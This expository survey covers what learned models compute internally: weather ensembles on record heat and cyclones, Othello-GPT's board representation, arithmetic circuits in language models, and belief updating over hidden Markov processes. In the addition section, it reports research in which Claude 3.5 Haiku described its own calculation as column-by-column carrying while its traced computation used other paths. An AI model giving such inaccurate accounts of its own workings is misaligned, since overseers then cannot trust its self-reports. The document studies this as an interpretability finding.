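Forecasting centres usually correct such faults statistically before they issue a forecast. Wessel and colleagues therefore fitted a simple correction to the physics ensemble, using its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Only 9–16% of records then exceeded every ensemble member, about the same as for WeatherNext2. So the large difference in missed records comes mostly from the raw physics ensemble's bias and narrow spread, rather than from a lack of physical knowledge. But the learned ensembles kept a smaller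 advantage. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and it reduced the error in their forecast probability by only 14%.

The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather in 2022, which contained 795,818 record-breaking readings. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles no longer consistently outperformed the physics ensemble. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, they did outperform it, but by a smaller margin. About 51% of station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with about 63% for the physics ensemble.

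These tests show which forecast of record heat was more useful in 2022, for one variable. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't isolate extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London is common in Seville, so a learned model may have been trained on many similar days from elsewhere. That would fit the evidence from Dubai and the failure on cyclones stronger than any in the training data.

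Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 journal papers, still conclude that physics-based models predict record-breaking weather better than learned models do. Almost all their evidence on records comes from learned models that make a single forecast and are trained on squared error. The results from learned ensembles make that conclusion doubtful for heat records. Zhang's comparison remains the best evidence on cold and wind records, and no one has yet repeated it with learned ensembles.

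### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Learned models forecast a cyclone's position better than its strength. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), an early comparison, includes a hurricane as an example. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted its track well but missed its low pressure and strong winds. Cyclones are steered by large-scale winds, which are common in the training data, but their strength depends on small, rare processes near the centre.

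Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted the positions of storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases that could be scored. GenCast did so in 78%. Both learned models still made the strongest winds too weak, whereas the physics ensemble came closer to the reference data.

ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that imitated it perfectly would underestimate them too. Developers had further trained both models on ECMWF's finer operational data, but the models' storms remained closer in strength to ERA5's. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the earlier training has a lasting influence. The study included only storms known to have formed, so it can't show how often the models forecast cyclones that never form.

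The learned models' storms were weak but otherwise fairly realistic. In nature, storms with lower central pressure tend to have stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation between pressure and wind of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so the model learned this relationship without being directly rewarded for it.

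Sun and colleagues had used a stricter test on FourCastNet. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone should balance the outward forces on the circling wind at every distance from the centre:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the storm's centre, and f represents the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this equation. FourCastNet's storms violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the training data included strong cyclones. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn that deep storms have strong winds without getting the forces right at each point. The results also concern different models, and nobody has reported the stricter test for FGN.

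In December 2022, a cold front crossed the western United States, and in places the temperature fell by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues describe a study by Russ Schumacher and others in which, three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models didn't reproduce the front's extreme temperature contrast. Schumacher's team suspected that the learned models had given the front the typical speed of past fronts, so they may have got the timing right for the wrong reason. A model that used this rule would fail on a front that moved unusually slowly.

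Some forecasters combine the two kinds of model because they have different strengths. A learned model guides the large-scale winds, and a numerical model computes the detail within them. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used the learned model Pangu-Weather, instead of a global numerical model, to supply the conditions at the edges of a regional numerical model. This extended useful forecasts of areas with more than 400 millimetres of rain from three days ahead to 8.5.

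## How a model of Othello tracks the board

A learned weather model receives the state of the atmosphere as input, but a language model receives only text, so it has to infer the current state of anything the text describes as changing. Researchers have studied this most closely with the board game Othello. A network trained only on lists of moves develops a nearly correct internal representation of the board, although it has too few layers to replay the game one move at a time.

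### Replaying a game

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. Players must place a disc on an empty square so that it and another of their discs enclose a straight line of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. All the enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. Since four of the 64 squares are full from the start, a game has at most 60 moves.

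A program can replay a game by storing the contents of the 64 squares. For each move, it checks the squares outwards from the new disc in up to eight directions, continuing in each direction while it finds opposing discs. If it then reaches one of the player's own discs, it flips the opposing discs in between. If it reaches an empty square or the edge first, it flips nothing in that direction. Replaying a full game this way takes at most 1,348 look-ups, the total number of squares on the lines leading out from the 60 playable squares. To list the legal moves, the program runs the same check from every empty square.

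The program has to apply the moves in order. A disc can flip many times during a game, and whether a move flips it depends on what is on the rest of the line at that moment.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT. It has eight layers, represents each position in the game with 512 numbers, and has about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square. As with the bins for planetary positions, each token starts as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4, or that there is a board at all.

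Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. Neither was trained to win. On new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% of the time for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it wasn't simply recalling whole games.

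### Reading the board and changing it

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing it. They adjusted the activity at several layers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the network's nine top-ranked squares and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach,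 with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network's representation of the board therefore helps determine which moves it predicts.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn. This is an exclusive-or, like the one in Rule 90, and no single weighted sum can compute it. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for colours. If errors fell independently on the 64 squares, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would decode about 77% of whole boards without error. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make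 the true share higher.

The new description also made editing easier. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer was enough to flip a disc, and the predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors on the altered board.

### Why eight layers can't replay 60 moves

Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network's activity which discs the latest move had flipped, and changing this information changed the predicted moves. The network can't work through a whole game by applying each move's flips to the previous board, although the flip information looks like part of such a step-by-step simulation.

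The obstacle to replaying the game move by move is that a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions in the text. If the fifth layer completes the board at every position, it must produce the board for move 40 without the finished board from move 39, which only later layers can fetch. If each layer instead applied one move to a board from the layer below, the model's eight layers would cover only eight moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full replay would need 60 layers.

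One layer can sometimes cover several steps, as with the lookup tables for cellular automata, but merging tables is as impractical here as it was for Rule 110 because each table would need about 3 × 10^30 entries. The network does roughly 50 million operations per token, far more than replaying the whole game takes, but it can't do enough steps in sequence. It must therefore work out most of the board in parallel from the list of moves.

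Empty squares are easy to track. A square never becomes empty again after someone plays on it, so the network only has to check whether the square's token appears in the list of moves. After the attention step in the first layer, a probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Checking the list is an exact shortcut, and nobody knows of one as simple for determining who owns each disc.

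### Many small rules

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three co-workers tried to reverse-engineer how the network works out who owns each square. Their best guess was that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules about small parts of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues describe one of the rules they found. A single neuron, one of the 2,048 units in each layer that process information at a position, carries it out. The neuron becomes active when a player has just taken A4, on the edge, and B4 and C4 are both occupied. It then pushes the network towards reading B4, C4 and D4 as that player's.

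Suppose Black plays A4 when White has discs on B4 and C4 and Black has one on D4. A replay program scans past the two white discs, reaches the black one and flips both white discs, so C4 becomes black. The neuron correctly pushes C4 towards black as well.

Suppose that B4 was already black, C4 was white, and A4 was legal because of a different line. The first disc along this line is black, so the program flips nothing here and C4 stays white. But the neuron responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to their colours, so it still pushes C4 towards black, and other rules have to outweigh it. Lin's group found that in such cases the network does eventually identify the right owner, but takes more layers to do so.

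Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network represents C4 as a score that is positive for black and negative for white, and that other rules have correctly set it to −3. The mistaken neuron adds 2, which leaves the score at −1, still white. If a second rule makes the same mistake, the score becomes +1 and the network wrongly represents C4 as black. The network also has to learn such rules separately for different parts of the board, because the A4 neuron does not respond to the same arrangement next to A5.

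Once a network has worked out the board, it can check for all the legal moves at once. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has opposing discs followed by one of the player's own, and each square has only 15 to 18 such patterns. Lin's group found neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

A long list of local rules isn't necessarily a heuristic. A programmer who rewrote the legality check for a parallel processor would also write a separate test for each square and line, and those tests would be right on every possible board. The A4 rule is a heuristic because it leaves out the colours of the discs. Editing may work on impossible boards because the edit supplies the board directly, and the layers that turn a board into legal moves seem to be close to exact.

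### What the rules leave out

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer.

They then chose a pattern that makes a particular square legal and silenced the neurons that their trees linked to it. As a control, they silenced the same neurons on boards where a different pattern made that square legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% for the control. These figures leave out squares near the centre, where the method worked less well. The neurons therefore contribute to the behaviour the trees describe. But in more than 90% of cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have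 other ways to predict it. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't fit simple local rules. Lin's group, too, could not exclude a more compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics.

The network's methods also seem to change during the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board, and that near the end the board itself became less accurate. They suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, since few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But the network still used the board after move 30, because editing it changed the predicted moves to match almost perfectly.

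### Boards that allow the same moves

Two different boards can have the same legal moves. A predictor doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next move, but it will need to once the games diverge. Vafa and colleagues used the method they had applied to planetary orbits to test whether networks ignore the difference. They trained their own 12-layer transformer on Othello, assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, and fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 examples at a time.

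The researchers scored how well each network told different boards apart, from 0 for a useless network to 1 for a perfect one. The transformer scored 0.63 on boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves. Four other types of network also scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one of these, a Mamba model, to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate those moves.

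This shows that the networks generalise from a few examples partly based on which moves are legal, but it doesn't show that they fail to represent the rest of the board. The examples were a narrow sample, all from ten-move openings that led to a single board. In another of the paper's experiments, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves was fine-tuned to tell which colour had more discs, which would be hard to work out from the legal moves alone. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't first learned to predict moves.

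### The case for a world model

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Their internal representations also matched closely once the researchers found a suitable mapping between them. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But models trained on the same games could also learn the same heuristics, so their agreement doesn't show how they compute the board.

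When Yuan and Søgaard's models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rate would have been below 0.2%. Newer results suggest that this increase may be specific to their test. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Othello-GPT generated 1,000 complete games, and 885 contained no illegal move, which works out at about one illegal move in every 500.

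Cao and colleagues also replaced single moves with illegal ones in computer-generated games of random legal moves. A linear probe could distinguish legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy using the network's activity. Another probe could usually identify whether an illegal move had landed on an occupied square, failed to trap any discs, or been legal only for the other player. The network's activity therefore reflects whether a move breaks the rules, but a reliable internal representation of the board would be enough for that, however the network computed it.

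The model's representation of the board also has more structure than a list of 64 separate squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and owners as distinct concepts that combine. Cao and colleagues found that a probe built on this principle was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe, and used little more than half as many parameters. A network can evidently represent the board systematically even if it computes that representation with a disorderly set of rules.

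### Holding a state without stepping it

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed, and distinguishes this from a model of how the state changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates a state, but likewise asks whether the network represents the board at each moment. Othello-GPT has a world model by that standard. The evidence is much weaker if a world model must also include the rule for how the state changes, as the definition used for the other cases here requires.

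*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model with an analogy. A creature calls out legal Othello moves, and you then find a grid it has made from two kinds of seed, showing the exact state of your game. It is fair to infer that the creature is keeping track of the board, but the finished grid wouldn't show how the creature had arranged it. It might have swapped the right seeds after every move, or laid out a new grid each time using rules of thumb about the moves it had heard. Othello-GPT seems to do something closer to the second.

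The two methods should differ on unusual positions. A replay program handles every legal position, because the same walk along eight lines works on every board. Rules fitted to training games should be accurate only where accuracy helped predict those games, so which positions are unusual depends on the training data.

An earlier paper by Vafa and others, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), supports this. It replaced some of the moves made by the two versions of Othello-GPT with other legal moves as they generated games. The version trained on random games still produced near-perfect games however often moves were replaced, but the championship version failed immediately. Expert players rarely make bad moves, so a strange but legal move made the game unlike those in the championship version's training data, whereas random games contain strange moves of every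 kind. The championship version had also trained on far fewer games, which may account for part of the difference.

In a more controlled test, Chawla and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the outermost discs in a trapped line flip. Many games stay legal under both sets of rules for a long time. The network kept a readable version of both boards, although its version of the variant's board became less accurate as the game went on.

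In another variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a player can move next to any of their own discs. Random games of this variant soon break the rules of Othello, so the researchers expected at most one of the 20 million training games to still be legal under both sets of rules beyond move 12. When they gave the network longer sequences that were legal under both, probes read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, even though the variant's probe worked well on typical games of the variant.

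The best prediction was to treat these sequences as Othello, since almost every such sequence in training came from Othello. But a program with both sets of rules could have replayed the moves equally well under either set. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the network's early layers towards the variant, the accuracy of its board rose to only 77%. Their intervention may have been too crude to bring out everything the network had learned. The remaining errors would also be expected if the network had learned to fill in the boards that were common in training, rather than a rule it could apply to any sequence of moves.

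## How a language model adds two numbers

Schools teach a step-by-step procedure that adds numbers of any length. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carry (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). If a and b are the digits in a column and c is the carry coming into it, each step computes:

digit written = last digit of a + b + c

carry passed on = 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, otherwise 0

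Numbers with n digits take n steps, and each step needs the carry from the one before.

A shortcut can also give the exact carries. Two digits that add up to 8 or less never pass on a carry, and two that add up to 10 or more always do. If they add up to 9, the column passes on whatever carry it receives. The carry into a column therefore depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. A network could find that column for every place in the sum at once, instead of working from right to left.

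Language models write numbers from left to right, so they have to write the leading digits before the digits that determine the carries. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for each whole number up to 999, rather than one for each digit, so the network has to get from the tokens for 36 and 59 to the token for 95 in one forward pass.

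### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether models that answer this way have learned a general procedure or memorised sums from their training data, and concluded that the models had done neither. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number was a single token.

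To find which components of the network matter, the researchers replaced each component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the prediction moved towards that prompt's answer. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late layers produced the answer. The important components alone scored 0.96, compared with 1 for the full model. This score measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer on sums that the full model already gets right, not the percentage of sums answered correctly.

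Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them responded to a recognisable pattern. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to operands in a certain range, to numbers with a certain remainder, such as even numbers, or to patterns of digits. The researchers defined these patterns by hand, and their software matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one. It counted a match when more than 60% of a neuron's preferred prompts overlapped with those the pattern should cover, so a neuron could match a pattern that it fitted only loosely.

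Together, such rules can produce a sum that none of them could produce alone. Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one rule gives a point to every number from 90 to 99, another to every number ending in 5, and another to every odd number. Then 95 gets three points, and no other number gets more than two.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by silencing the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on sums it didn't cover, but the other rules were usually enough to produce the answer. Silencing neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy far more than silencing equally many neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, silencing 25 relevant neurons in each layer left almost no correct answers.

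The model could get a sum wrong because too few rules cover it, or because the rules that cover it support the right answer too weakly. The researchers compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that, on average, more rules covered the sums that the model got wrong, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. The difference in support was too small to reliably predict which sums the model would get wrong. Some neurons also fail to respond to sums that their rule should cover.

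### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The method, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute contains 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

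One path through the network estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. A separate path computed the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair, which activated one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The trace has no separate step for carrying the 1. Forgetting the carry would give 85, but 85 is too far from the estimate. In this simplified picture, the method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. An estimate of 89 would wrongly give 85. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be that close, so the network would need some other way to find the middle digits.

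When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Claude therefore predicted well what a person would write, but described its own forward pass incorrectly.

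The feature for 6 + 9 also became active in text that contained no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses a general component and hasn't just memorised 36 + 59. The evidence for the full account of the sum is less complete, because the substitute model only approximates the original. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

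### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how models represent the numbers they add. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In all three models, the internal representation of a number was close to a combination of a straight line and four circles. When the number increases by 1, the representation moves one step along the line and a fixed angle around each circle. It completes a turn of the four circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

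On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles and dropping any full turns:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
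| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

The largest circle, with period 100, would be almost enough to identify the sum if the model had perfect precision. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line can help distinguish sums such as 36 and 136, which have the same position on every circle.

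To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored the model's internal activity for the original number at one layer. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the original answer's score by 8.34. Using activity calculated from the helix formula instead raised the score by 7.21, while using activity calculated from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The researchers also found the helix for the sum at the last position. Layers 14 to 18 seemed to build it, and later layers turned it into an answer.

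The researchers couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suggest that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, with a and b as angles. The tests therefore provide strong evidence about what the network represents before and after the addition, but weaker evidence about how it adds.

### Rules and circles in the same neurons

These accounts seem to conflict, because one describes a collection of rules and another describes an algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a way to connect the accounts in Llama 3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of its neurons, that were important for addition. Silencing these reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the layer's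 other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on its group's circle, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is. A group's arrows add up to one that points towards the correct sum. For example, one of the two neurons with period 2 becomes active when an even number is added to an odd one. On its own, this neuron follows a rule about remainders, like the ones Nikankin and colleagues found, and together with its partner it gives the sum's position on the circle with period 2.

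The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this account. A circle with a long period gives a rough size, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. But nobody has shown that Claude combines them in the same way as Llama.

The model used the same neurons to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It first computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February. When the researchers moved the intermediate sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14.

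Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as part of a wider set of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods in the same model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic number representations like these across many language models. In models trained on addition from scratch, however, whether this structure appears depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

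Rotation is a shortcut that avoids adding column by column and carrying digits, and it gives the right sum for every pair of numbers in its range if the network executes it precisely. Its individual parts can look like heuristics. For example, the rule that an even number plus an odd number is odd narrows down the answer without finding it. But that rule is always true, unlike the rule in Othello-GPT that ignores the colours of the discs. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of its sums wrong because it executes a sound method imprecisely.

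The range of numbers a method can handle matters more than whether we call it a simulation or a heuristic. The school method applies the same rule to every column, however long the numbers are, but a helix can represent only as many numbers as the network can tell apart. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model can also use exact and heuristic computations side by side. Finding one therefore doesn't rule out the other.

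### Longer numbers

Long numbers take several tokens, so the network has to carry correctly from one token to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that, when a model adds several numbers, its internal activity forms a cluster for each output digit, subdivided by the incoming carry.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) also used probes to read carries from versions of Olmo-3-7B, then tried to change those carries. A successful change would alter one digit of the answer and leave the others the same. Replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. A more selective replacement produced it in at most 12.5% of cases. These results give little evidence that the model uses the representation the probes found, although the carry may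 be spread across the network in a form that these methods miss.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The test doesn't isolate a single forward pass, because a long answer takes several passes and some of these models can reason before they answer.

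Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was misaligning the digits of the two numbers. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. GPT-5 made fewer errors when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so at other lengths the last group has only one or two digits.

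The other common mistake was a wrong carry when a column added up to exactly 9 or 10, where a small error in an estimate would change whether there is a carry. These columns are no harder than others for a pupil who follows the school method, so the pattern suggests that the models estimate some carries instead of working them out column by column.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline in this way, and the models' errors on them were roughly independent. If a model got 98% of borderline carries right, it would get all 20 in a typical 100-digit sum about 67% of the time. A rule that looks almost perfect on short numbers can therefore fail often on long ones.

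Networks also learn to add in a different order from the school method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition learn the leading digit first and the ones digit last, although carries move from the ones digit toward the leading digit.

Multiplication shows more clearly how much a model can do without written working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models correctly answer more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but even leading models cannot do five-digit multiplication. The school method needs nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 25 for five-digit numbers, which also require many more additions and carries.

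### Written steps and code

A model that writes out the school method can use one or more forward passes for each column. Each column has only 200 possible cases, since there are 10 × 10 pairs of digits and two possible carries. Heuristics that reliably handled those cases and found the next column could add numbers of any length that fits in the model's input. Relying on heuristics within each pass therefore does not limit what the model can compute over many passes, which agrees with the theorems on chain of thought.

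Written steps help only if each is small enough for the network. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network trying to multiply 983 by 43. The network correctly wrote the six partial products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add all six without writing any intermediate sums, and gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. Writing a running total would have replaced this step with five additions of two numbers, a task the network did almost perfectly.

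The quality of the written steps also affects accuracy. Dalton tested three successive versions of Olmo on sums with two, four and six digits. Writing out the steps improved the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points but gave no statistically significant gain in the earlier two. These figures cover only problems where the model finished both with and without written steps, and the difference in gain between the first and final versions wasn't significant either. In a more informative test, Dalton gave each version the steps that another had written. All three did better with the final version's steps than with those from the earlier versions, so the text itself contained results that a different network could use.

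Telling a model to follow a particular procedure can also make its errors more regular. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a simple formula to the accuracy of several models on sums of increasing length. The formula didn't fit the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model until the prompt told the model to split the numbers into digits and write out each step. Without those instructions, the model may have been switching between methods at different lengths, but the experiment didn't include an examination of its internal computation.

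A model that can run code can leave the addition to an ordinary program, which performs the carrying exactly. The model only has to recognise that a calculation is needed, write the right instruction and report the output. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution remained far more accurate on long numbers than the models without it. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

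Language models that write out long reasoning and use tools can now do much more than arithmetic. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could run scripts and search the web, and 46 when it could only run scripts. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the error was in the human solution.

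With web access, the model wrote about 920,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 per problem, with one forward pass per token. The problems mostly required known methods in new settings rather than new theories. Each system attempted the full set only once under each condition. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed with web access required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve, which is the reverse of an ordinary calculation.

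## Why predicting a hidden process differs from running it

A sum has one right answer, and a list of Othello moves determines the board. But most text is consistent with several possible writers, moods or purposes, and a good predictor has to weigh them. This is a different task from running the process that produced the text, and it can take more memory and computation.

### Two writers and one forecast

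Suppose a text contains only the words "yes" and "no", and a single writer chose every word independently. Writer A writes "yes" 90% of the time and writer B writes it 10% of the time. Before we see any words, A and B are equally likely to be the writer. The text starts "yes, yes, no".

Writer A would produce these words with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and writer B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that A is writing is therefore 0.081/0.090, or 0.9, and the right forecast of another "yes" is

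0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Neither writer says "yes" 82% of the time. A predictor that picked the likelier writer, A, and simulated A perfectly would give "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its average log-loss on the next word would be 0.50, compared with 0.47 if it forecast 0.82. It could produce words with the right frequencies by choosing A nine times in ten and B otherwise, then simulating whichever it chose. But it would first have to calculate the nine-in-ten probability, which neither writer does.

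This calculation has an exact shortcut. Each "yes" multiplies the odds on A by nine and each "no" divides them by nine, so the predictor only needs the number of yeses minus the number of noes.

### Beliefs about a changing source

In a hidden Markov process, the source itself can change. It is always in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it should give to the hidden states after what it has seen. Each new symbol changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

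b' = bT(x) / (bT(x)1)

Here b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new symbol. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying b by T(x) gives, for each state, the probability that the source emits x and ends up there. The 1 is a column of ones, so bT(x)1 is the sum of those probabilities, which is the total probability of x and the correct forecast of x before it appears. Dividing bT(x) by this total makes the new belief, b', add up to 1.

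Many experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, and each other letter with probability 0.075. A program that runs Mess3 has to remember only the current state.

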